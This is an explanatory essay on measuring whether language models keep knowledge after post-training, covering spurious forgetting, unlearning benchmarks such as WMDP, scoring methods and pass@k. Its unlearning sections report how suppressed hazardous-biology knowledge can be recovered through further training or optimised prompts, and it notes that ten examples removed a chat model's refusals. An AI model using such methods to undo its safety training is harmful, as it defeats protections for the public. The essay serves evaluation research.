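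Good calibration is equally weak evidence that a model has retained its knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to minimise calibration error, and it reached an ECE near zero with 25% accuracy, the same as guessing. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, despite having far less knowledge. Calibration is a separate ability, and any claim that a model retained it after post-training requires a separate measurement.

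Developers rarely report calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. Developers could easily add them for letter-scored benchmarks, because the software already computes the four probabilities needed.

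## Whether a lower score means lost knowledge

Just as an unchanged score can hide a loss, a lower score after post-training doesn't have to mean that the model has forgotten anything.

Suppose a model correctly answers a question about what keeps soup hot before post-training but gets it wrong afterward. Post-training may have erased the knowledge that a thermos keeps soup hot, so that no prompt or brief training brings it back. The model may still have the knowledge but no longer apply it by default, perhaps because it now treats the question as a request for a recipe. Or it may have become worse at picking from a list, so that it chooses "a bowl" even though it would write "a thermos" if no options were given. All three changes lower the score, but only the first removes knowledge from the weights.

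### Forgetting that training can reverse

A language model has to infer from the prompt which task it faces. With T standing for the possible tasks:

P(right answer | prompt) = Σ_T P(T | prompt) × P(right answer | prompt, T)

Suppose a model treats a prompt as a factual question with probability 0.95, and answers correctly 90% of the time when it does so and never otherwise. Its accuracy is 85.5%. If fine-tuning on customer-service replies lowers the 0.95 to 0.20, accuracy falls to 18%, although the model recalls facts as well as before. A prompt that makes the task obvious could undo the fall. (The formula describes behavior. It doesn't require the model to store a list of tasks.)

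Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) explained forgetting through this kind of implicit inference. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) cite them in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term spurious forgetting for a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They argue that the model loses task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

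To test whether the model still had the old facts, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. The practice half didn't contain the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored near zero. After this practice, checkpoints from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the final checkpoint scored 96%. Without it, the final checkpoint scored about 20%. If anything, this comparison understates the recovery, because they measured the fall on the first token of the answer and the recovery on the whole answer.

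Training on half of the old questions is a lot of training, so this experiment doesn't show that a small amount is enough. Another experiment came closer to showing that. Ten training examples removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of harmful requests, and ten examples of refusals brought its safety score back to about 99%. But refusal is a behavior, and the same result may not hold for factual knowledge.

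*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment mostly extends only a few tokens into a reply, so a change at the start can look like lost knowledge. If that is right, letter scoring is unusually vulnerable to this spurious forgetting because it uses only the first token.

### Hidden facts and eroded facts

Palit and colleagues found a case in which a model partly recovered facts it had appeared to forget. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, giving each group its own half of the possible answers (cities, employers and so on). Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. The A facts never reappeared in training, so the recovery must have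 come from knowledge the model had retained.

The collapse happens because the new examples all push the model towards the same half of the answers. This moves its internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction. For an old fact a, the change in the logits since the start of fine-tuning is:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c is the average change over all A facts of the same type, and v_a is the part of the change specific to each fact. When Palit and colleagues subtracted c, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

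This matters for likelihood scoring because a shared shift can change what the model writes without changing how it ranks a given set of options. Suppose the model's logits for a person's hometown are 6 for Boston, 4 for Denver and 3 for Lyon, and only Lyon belongs to B's half. If the shift adds 5 to Lyon, the model writes "Lyon". On a question that lists Boston, Denver and other cities from A's half, it would still choose Boston. If the list included Lyon, the model would choose Lyon and appear to have forgotten the correct answer. In a simplified version of Palit and colleagues' model, most A facts still had the correct answer ranked first within A's half at the lowest point of the collapse, though they did not run a multiple-choice test.

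They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, on two kinds of new facts. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered, even after the model had learned every new fact. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. So a score can stay low until the end of training even though most of the knowledge is still in the weights. The experiment covers only one model, and the two kinds of facts differ in more than one way.

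Longer training makes real loss of knowledge more likely. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output. But they could still interpret those rules in a given text, and continue it correctly, for orders of magnitude more steps. Their internal representations degraded only after that.

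Luo and colleagues explain the delay by attributing the change in output to a steady push on the weights and the loss of representations to random noise. With learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight by about η × t in t steps, while noise moves it by about η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for the push and 1/η² for the noise. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the change in output take three times as long and the loss of representations nine times as long. Their runs at three learning rates fit this prediction.

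They found a similar gap in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French degraded only after about 100. Until then it could relearn French immediately, but afterwards it relearned much less readily. Evidence from larger models is limited, since two Qwen coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed the gap only in some cases. The experiments also cover only supervised fine-tuning, so the timing may differ under reinforcement learning.

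### Scores that developers want to lower

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. The goal is a lower score on questions about that knowledge, and evaluators usually treat a drop to chance-level accuracy as success.

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks, and the team removed anything it considered sensitive. Researchers now use a smaller version with about 3,670 questions, by the counts in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

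Li and colleagues used letter scoring to test their own unlearning method:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The paper argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A model might hold knowledge that its output probabilities don't reveal, so the paper also tests linear probes trained on the model's internal activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence that the knowledge isn't just superficially hidden, although a linear probe can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form.

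Other papers used the score to judge whether unlearning had succeeded. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states that an accuracy close to 0.25 indicates success.

### Why a score near chance is ambiguous

That last method trains a classifier to recognise questions on the unwanted topics and corrupts the prompt when it finds one. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that the first version of the classifier relied on the heading above each question. The headings of the MMLU questions it had to leave alone generally contained the word "college", while those of the WMDP questions did not. Without the headings, the classifier was right only 37% of the time. The near-chance WMDP score had therefore depended on recognising the test and was weak evidence of what the model knew.

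*ICCU* (2026) puts rules in the prompt and adds a fifth option, E, for questions that match a rule. Its scoring is designed to push expected accuracy on those questions towards 25%, the chance level. Because the method works through the prompt, the score can fall to chance while all the knowledge remains in the weights.

A lower score may also mean that the model is declining to answer. *Leak@k* (2025) added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to WMDP's biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, and a model trained with an unlearning method called NPO chose it 94.2% of the time. Scoring only the four original options would not have revealed this preference, but the preference doesn't show whether the NPO model still knows the answers. That model also often wrote gibberish, so the training had probably damaged more than its willingness to answer.

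The rank a model gives the correct option contains more information than accuracy, which only records whether that option came first. On four-option questions, a model with no relevant knowledge should rank the correct option first, second, third and last about equally often. If the correct option came first on 25% of questions and last on 55%, accuracy would be exactly at chance, but the rankings would still distinguish correct options from wrong ones. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) records these ranks for models that process images and text, and repeats each question with the correct answer in each of the four positions.

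Unlearning can also damage the ability to pick an option. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each of a set of ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts used for unlearning. They first removed questions for which the new option might be correct. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. After RMU, the unlearning method from a later version of the WMDP paper, the model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance. Missing knowledge can't explain the fall, because the question and the correct answer had not changed. WMDP questions are full of such terms, so the same effect could account for part of the drop in WMDP scores.

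A score above chance is ambiguous as well. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. For the cybersecurity questions, *SHRED* (2026) checked whether long words from the correct answers appear in the texts that unlearning is supposed to remove. Only 46.1% of the answers had at least one such word there, and many matches were coincidental. A method could therefore remove everything the model had learned from those texts and still leave a score well above the 25% expected by chance.

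### How *Deep Ignorance* reduced the ambiguity

O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about hazardous biology out of the training data instead of removing the knowledge afterwards. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Unlearning studies usually lack a comparison model that never saw most of the relevant text. Filtering provides one, although it happens before post-training.

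To reduce guessing, they gave three other language models only the options, without the questions. These models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. The 868 that remained formed a shortcut-resistant set. Letter-scored accuracy on each set was:

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Shortcut-resistant questions |
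|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filters lowered accuracy by 17 to 24 points on the guessable questions and by 9 points on the shortcut-resistant ones. Guessing well may require some familiarity with the subject, so the two kinds of questions don't cleanly separate knowledge from shortcuts.

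They also built a cloze set of 1,076 questions, excluding questions that make sense only with all the options shown. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on it, and the filtered models scored about 25%, which is roughly chance. This suggests that cues in the options account for at least part of the filtered models' above-chance scores when they answer by letter. But cloze scores have little room to fall, because even capable models score low. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full question set when answering by letter, but only 46.3% on the cloze set. A model could therefore keep some knowledge and still have a cloze score close to chance.

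O'Brien and colleagues ran two more tests of whether filtering had damaged the models' ability to choose an option. First, because filtering might have removed practice with the multiple-choice format, they trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both models gained about 2 points on the shortcut-resistant questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. Second, they wrote 1,000 new questions and tested models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage, so they could still read a question and choose an option.

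Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on chosen topics. Models trained this way did poorly even when given the answer, so missing facts can't fully account for their low scores. An open-book test like this is a simple check for any post-trained model whose score has fallen.

### What recovery can show

Suppressed knowledge can sometimes be recovered. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, models with circuit breaking and filtered models both started with low hazardous-biology scores. Further training on unrelated text raised the scores of the models with circuit breaking but not those of the filtered models. The filtered models served as a control, showing that the unrelated text did not itself teach the answers.

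Without such a control, a recovery test can mislead. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions about fictitious authors it could not have known about. Its accuracy rose significantly on other questions from the same set, apparently because the questions shared patterns. If the model had first undergone unlearning, an evaluator might have mistaken this rise for recovered knowledge.

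Prompts can also supply answers. Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a copy of a small model that had memorised WMDP's biology questions. Adding this prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had neither memorised the questions nor undergone unlearning.

Shortcuts may also inflate the apparent recovery of knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attempt to restore the model's knowledge. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits the other evidence of guessing on WMDP.

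### Comparing letter, cloze and written scores

If evaluators score the same questions in several ways, each explanation for a fall predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | Letter score | Cloze score | Written answer, no options shown | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge erased | Falls | Falls | Falls | Other prompts and brief training restore little |
| Knowledge not applied by default | May hold | May hold | Falls | A clearer prompt or brief practice restores it |
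| Worse at picking options | Falls | Holds | Holds | Lettered questions on easy or unrelated topics also suffer |

The clearest case is when the letter score falls while other scores hold steady. If the model still writes the right answer without being shown the options, it has the knowledge, and the fault probably lies in comparing the options or in symbol binding.

A drop in the written-answer score alone is harder to interpret. It could come from refusals, a new language or an extraction error. It could also mean that the model can still pick out the correct answer from given options but can no longer produce it without them, which many people would call a partial loss of knowledge. The earlier results for OLMo-3-7B suggest that the knowledge may not be a single thing that is either present or erased.

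Deep suppression can lower all the scores, just as erasure can. Circuit breaking lowered both letter and cloze scores about as much as filtering did, but its effect was reversible. No combination of scores from that one checkpoint would have distinguished suppression from erasure.

Different measures of accuracy can also support different conclusions about whether a model has recovered unlearned knowledge. In one test by Feng and colleagues, an optimised prompt brought an unlearned model's letter accuracy on WMDP biology to 53.9%, close to its original level, but only 26.3% of its written answers were right. The prompt may have revived enough knowledge to recognise an answer, or it may only have restored skill at choosing letters. The same two explanations are possible for models unlearned with NPO, which regained their letter accuracy but not their cloze accuracy after further training.

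Asking for a written letter adds little independent evidence. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that letter scoring and two rules for reading generated answers ranked 20 models almost identically when the prompt listed the options. Removing the options makes the written test more informative only if the scoring changes too. Without the options, a rule that accepted any answer containing the right letter gave one untrained base model 87%, and it still gave the model 84% when the key was a wrong letter. Matching the text of the correct option instead gave 15%. Scoring replies against a deliberately wrong key is an easy way to catch this kind of error.

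Real checkpoints may combine all these causes, with some facts erased and others hidden. If accuracy falls by 20 points and a controlled recovery test restores 15, at least 15 points of the fall were reversible. The training erased at most the other 5, and possibly less, because a different prompt or more practice might have restored some of those too.

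## Reasoning and other skills that option scoring leaves out

A recovery test can reveal facts that a model still holds but no longer produces. But many of the abilities that post-training changes, such as working through a calculation, involve writing many tokens rather than recalling a stored fact. Likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities before it has written anything.

### Why reasoning needs text

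Suppose a question asks how many 0.75-litre flasks a cook needs to serve 0.3 litres of soup to each of 14 people, with the options 4, 5, 6 and 7. The soup comes to 4.2 litres, which would fill 5.6 flasks, so the answer is 6. A model that writes out these steps can use each result to compute the next. Under letter scoring, it has to choose a letter without writing any steps. Cloze scoring doesn't let it write them either, because each option is a single digit.

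In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 60 need only recall and 40 need several steps of reasoning. A model gets 45 of the recall questions right whether or not it writes out its reasoning. It gets 14 of the multi-step questions right without written reasoning and 22 with it. It therefore scores 59% when graded by the likelihood of each answer letter and 67% when it reasons in writing. If reinforcement learning raises the 22 to 34, the written score rises to 79%. If a different round of training lowers the 22 to 14, the written score falls to 59%. The letter score can stay at 59% in both cases, because neither change affects the answers the model gives without written reasoning.

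Part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from how a model starts and continues its working. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that forcing a base model to open its solutions with the token "Alright" recovered 35% of that gain on its own. Training could make "Alright" far more probable without changing a letter score, which uses only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

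Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how much training changed the log-probability of each of 2,048 tokens of mathematical text. Half of the total change came from the 5% of positions where Qwen3-14B had been least certain, and Verma concludes that training edits almost only these decision points. Log-probability exaggerates this concentration. Raising a token's logit by 0.5 changes its log-probability by 0.22 if the token started at 50%, but by only 0.0004 if it started at 99.9%, so the log-probabilities of confident tokens would barely change even if training had shifted each token's logit by the same amount.

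### Gemma 4 with and without thinking

Sick and colleagues scored their Gemma 4 checkpoints by likelihood with thinking (reasoning before the reply) off, and by written answers with it on.

They compared two ways of training a model on exercises it had written itself. In self-training, the model learns to match a slowly updated copy of itself that has also been given a worked solution. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that do better than the rest. Here it rewarded agreement with the model's own proposed answer, which could be wrong. The table shows the changes in points for two sizes of Gemma 4.

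| Model | Benchmark | Self-training, likelihood | Self-training, thinking | GRPO, likelihood | GRPO, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MMLU | +10.2 | +1.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| E2B | GPQA | +4.0 | +6.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| E2B | HellaSwag | +7.5 | +2.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| E4B | MMLU | +7.6 | +4.1 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| E4B | GPQA | +6.1 | +4.1 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| E4B | HellaSwag | +4.5 | +2.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

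After GRPO, E2B's likelihood-scored MMLU result barely changed, while its accuracy with thinking rose 4.5 points on GPQA and 2.3 on GSM8K. E4B improved on all three likelihood-scored benchmarks, but its accuracy with thinking fell 0.6 points on MMLU and 1.2 on GSM8K. These changes are small. Repeated runs of self-training had standard deviations of up to 1.2 points, and the 4.5-point gain on GPQA amounts to nine questions.

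The self-training results are clearer because the changes are larger. When Sick and colleagues trained E2B on the topics of MMLU and HellaSwag together, all five of its likelihood scores rose, by 1.5 to 9.4 points. Its accuracy on MATH-500, which required written solutions and was run with thinking on, fell from 56.5% to 48.0%. Training on the topics of MMLU and GSM8K instead raised MATH-500 accuracy by 7.6 points. The MMLU likelihood score rose by a similar amount both times (9.4 and 11.3 points), so it did not indicate which model had become worse at mathematics.

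Averaging didn't reveal the loss either. The first of these models scored 0.2 points higher on average across the four benchmarks outside the training topics, because gains on three likelihood-scored tests outweighed the fall on MATH-500.

Sick and colleagues report a 0% rate of parsing failures and invalid answers for every model and benchmark, before and after training. The drop on MATH-500 therefore comes from wrong answers and can't be due to a change in how often the model boxed its answers. Such a change accounted for most of the gain measured in Raj and colleagues' model. Any comparison of written answers could report the rate of parsing failures and invalid answers.

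The zero failure rate doesn't explain why E2B's two MMLU gains differ so much. Testing E2B on written answers with thinking off would separate the effect of thinking from that of the scoring method. A gain of about ten points on that test would mean E2B had become better at answering without reasoning, while a gain of about one point would mean the likelihood gain came mostly from the scoring method. The likelihood score clearly left out much of what E2B could do. Even before training, E2B scored 32 points higher on MMLU with thinking than by likelihood, a gap three times as large as the larger gain.

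Verma's Qwen3 model shows why it helps to test the mode people will use. After training on mathematics, it improved on competition problems with reasoning off but lost half its accuracy with reasoning on. The training didn't have to cause this loss. When Verma froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA, accuracy with reasoning on stayed at 46.7%, about where it had started.

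### First attempts and many attempts

Written answers can also support two opposite conclusions about the same training. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed, and pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula has the same form as the one for rewordings of a question, but here the prompt stays fixed and the sampled replies differ. Evaluators who have drawn n attempts, c of them correct, estimate the value for each problem as:

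pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

Suppose a model solves one problem on 60% of attempts and another on 5%. Its average pass@1 is 32.5%, and its average pass@64 is about 98%, because it has a 96% chance of solving even the harder problem at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the 60% to 90% and lowers the 5% to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

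Verma found a much weaker version of this in Qwen3-14B after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Pass@1 rose 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, or from 20 of the 30 test problems to 19. Repeating the test could easily reverse that one-problem difference, because a model that solves a problem on one attempt in a hundred will solve it in only 47% of runs of 64 attempts. Verma nevertheless calls the result decisive for this setup, and cancelled a longer training run because of it. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed, which is better evidence that it gained no new abilities, though ten problems are few.

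Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how rare solutions could disappear. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on checkable answers.) If one attempt in 100 succeeds and the algorithm samples eight attempts per group, 92% of groups contain no success. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so a group of failures provides almost no training signal for that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the shared weights and may make the rare solution even rarer before the algorithm reinforces it. In Zhou's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B lost the ability to solve such problems when trained with ordinary GRPO. Holding the model close to its starting probabilities on risky problems preserved that ability and also improved pass@1.

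*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a stronger claim for a simplified model in which problems share a set of solution strategies. Once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. But real training need not produce a loss at large k. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model beats its supervised starting point at every k. With 256 attempts, it solves 33 problems that the supervised checkpoint doesn't, and fails on one that the checkpoint solves.

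Multiple-choice questions can't usefully measure many-attempt accuracy, because a model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. Measuring it requires open-ended questions whose answers are hard to guess. Many-attempt accuracy matters most to users who can identify the correct attempt, for example by running tests on a program. For users who read only the first reply, Verma's model had improved slightly.

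### What broader test batteries find

Mathematics is only one of the skills a retention claim might cover. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on question-and-answer pairs about engineering or biomedicine, then tested each on five general benchmarks. They used fixed subsets of between 64 and 285 questions. Their remedy, replay, has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, and during fine-tuning keeps the new model's token probabilities close to the original's on those answers. Changes are in points, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject:

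| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Ordinary fine-tuning | Range over the six | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that software can check | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | −2.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve varied reasoning problems | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | −0.7 |
| HumanEval+ | Write short programs that pass tests | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | −1.0 |
| MATH-500 | Solve competition mathematics | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | −0.2 |
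| MMLU | Nothing in writing (scored by likelihood) | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | −1.3 |

A developer who relied on the last row would have concluded that ordinary fine-tuning was harmless, and might have preferred it to replay. The two methods differ by two or three questions in that row, but by about 34 points on average across the four benchmarks with written answers.

The fine-tuned models had learned to give short answers like those in their training data. Their median reply on IFEval shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. Formatting explains part of the damage, since the share of BIG-Bench Hard answers that the software couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. Prompting the models for full working might restore some of the rest, as it did for the GPT-4.1 model that Li and colleagues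 trained. The table is therefore a much better measure of performance in use than of what the models could still do under ideal conditions.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, try to keep these apart. They sort capabilities into three groups:

- "CAN" covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning, faithfulness to sources, and robustness to rewording or a change of language.
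- "WILL" covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes, and how long its replies are.
- "HOW" covers how reliably it carries out a request, for instance whether it keeps to a format, calls tools correctly, cites sources, and remembers earlier turns.

They adapt 28 existing benchmarks to measure these. They test robustness by rewording MMLU questions. To test format, they require answers in a fixed structure and count how many the software can parse. Another language model grades the answers for 14 of the 52 metrics. They report each result as a percentage change from the starting model's score, so a fall from 50% to 45% correct counts as −10%.

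The team trained seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. Supervised fine-tuning on the legal data had these effects, averaged over the sizes in each family:

| Capability | How it is measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Accuracy on facts, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Coverage of relevant points | Language-model judge | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
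| Length of replies | Length and number of sentences | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Instruction following | Share of requirements met | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

The losses in the first row came mainly from mathematics and code. Llama and Gemma also got worse at keeping track of a conversation, by 16.6% and 10.2%.

A short set of benchmarks can miss a large loss, such as one in Qwen that this table does not show. After training on legal data, Qwen's largest version, with 80 billion parameters, fell 16.4% on multilingual tests while rising 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval. Similarly, the Indian-language model's multiple-choice scores rose even as it began answering in English. Exposing Qwen's loss took questions in other languages. Switching from likelihood scoring to written answers would not have exposed it, because Thede and colleagues had their models generate replies throughout.

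With matched data and settings, preference training with DPO lowered results by 2.7% on average, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning. DPO left knowledge largely intact, but multilingual results still fell by around 9%, and Llama's refusal of unsafe requests weakened by 7.1%.

Some of the largest "losses" CapTrack reports are debatable. Shorter replies count as a loss, for example, but many users would welcome them. Gemma's willingness to attempt requests with missing information fell by 54.9%, which is a problem in a brainstorming tool but may be desirable in a legal one. Thede and colleagues accept that how to judge such changes depends on the application, so developers who use CapTrack to find what changed still have to decide which changes are harmful.

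### When a narrow test is enough

MMLU was never meant to test letter-writing or Tamil, and the results from Shi and colleagues show why a stable test of stored knowledge is worth having. Their fine-tuned models wrote such short and irregular replies that a written test might have confused facts the models had forgotten with answers the scorer had failed to read. Likelihood scoring avoided that problem. The stable MMLU score suggested that fine-tuning had mostly damaged how the models responded, which is also what replay repaired.

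They also checked the largest MMLU decline under replay, 4.6 points, and found that the four options still held nearly all the probability at the scored position, so a change in how the model began its replies was unlikely to have caused the decline. With that check, the score is reasonable evidence for a claim such as "the model still ranks the right option first on these questions about as often as before".

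A developer about to publish a model's weights may need this kind of claim, because other people can change the model's behavior by retraining it but can't easily restore facts it has lost.

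## Changes on single questions and the sample size needed

After post-training, a model may rank the right option first about as often as before, but on different questions. It might stop choosing the vacuum flask for the soup but start answering a question about tides correctly, which would leave its score unchanged. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 on exams showed rises on some exams offsetting falls on others, and the same happens between questions within a single test.

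### How gains and losses cancel

In this invented case, two checkpoints answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 632 | 68 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 702 | 298 | 1,000 |

Accuracy goes from 70.0% to 70.2%. The model now fails 68 questions it used to get right, and gets 70 right that it used to fail. Researchers usually call the first group forgetting and the second backward transfer, because later training has improved performance on something older. Churn is the two together as a share of all questions:

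churn = (lost + gained) / n

net change = (gained − lost) / n

Here churn is 13.8% and the net change is 0.2 points. The two accuracies alone are consistent with any churn from 0.2% to 59.8%, so evaluators can measure it only by comparing the checkpoints question by question.

Some papers, such as *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere* (2026), also count as churn questions on which a model switches from one wrong answer to another. These switches show that behavior has changed but can't affect accuracy, and the figures below exclude them unless stated otherwise. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) uses the narrower count to compare two prompts for the same model, a case where churn can occur without any change in the weights.

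Whether it matters that a model gains some correct answers and loses others depends on the claim. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that one piece of knowledge can't replace another, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. That is right for claims about particular knowledge, but a user whose questions resemble a random draw from the benchmark can expect as many correct answers as before if gains balance losses.

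### Forgetting and gains in released models

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 post-trained models with the checkpoints they came from on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. They used written answers instead of likelihood scoring. The models reasoned step by step and ended with a letter, with tokens sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Base models also got solved examples to teach them the format.

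The table shows a selection of their results, in percentage points and after a correction for lucky guesses:

| Training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More initial-style training, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
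| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | s1.1-14B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | INTELLECT-2 (32B) | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly low to moderate, and lower than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. Instruction tuning caused somewhat less forgetting in larger models, with 8.5 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 6.7 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. Reasoning training from a base model brought larger gains, mainly in mathematics and logic. Small reasoning datasets changed chat models relatively little. Results with large datasets varied so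 widely that no single factor explained them.

Qwen2.5-14B, in the second row, gained about 0.9 points overall, and a model report would present a result like this as evidence of retention. But the model lost 23.4 points and gained only 5.1 on the questions that Harmon and colleagues group as knowledge, while it lost 6.2 and gained 17.8 on those they group as mathematics.

I would not read the second of those figures as a loss of nearly a quarter of the model's facts.

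The knowledge group combines two sections of MMLU with a reading test and an object-counting task. The culture group, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points and gained 3.9, has one task about sports and one about recommending films.

On MMLU, the base models answered without reasoning, while the post-trained models reasoned first. Most of the mathematics group comes from MMLU, so part of the 17.8-point gain may come only from writing out the reasoning.

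Format also accounts for some of the losses. When the options were numbers, some models trained on code wrote the number instead of the option's letter, and others put the answer inside a Python program. Harmon and colleagues say that these models' results depend heavily on the rule used to extract answers. They also caution that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the evaluation failed to elicit it.

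They treat supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together because the two produced similar patterns. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on other tasks considerably more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain on the target task. This is better evidence about the two methods because the paper compares them on the same target tasks, whereas released models also differ in their data and starting points. However, it measures forgetting by average scores, which can hide losses on single questions under either method.

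### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that guesses right before training and wrong afterwards appears to have forgotten something it never knew. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. There are then k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so a model with accuracy a has this share of lucky guesses:

lucky = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

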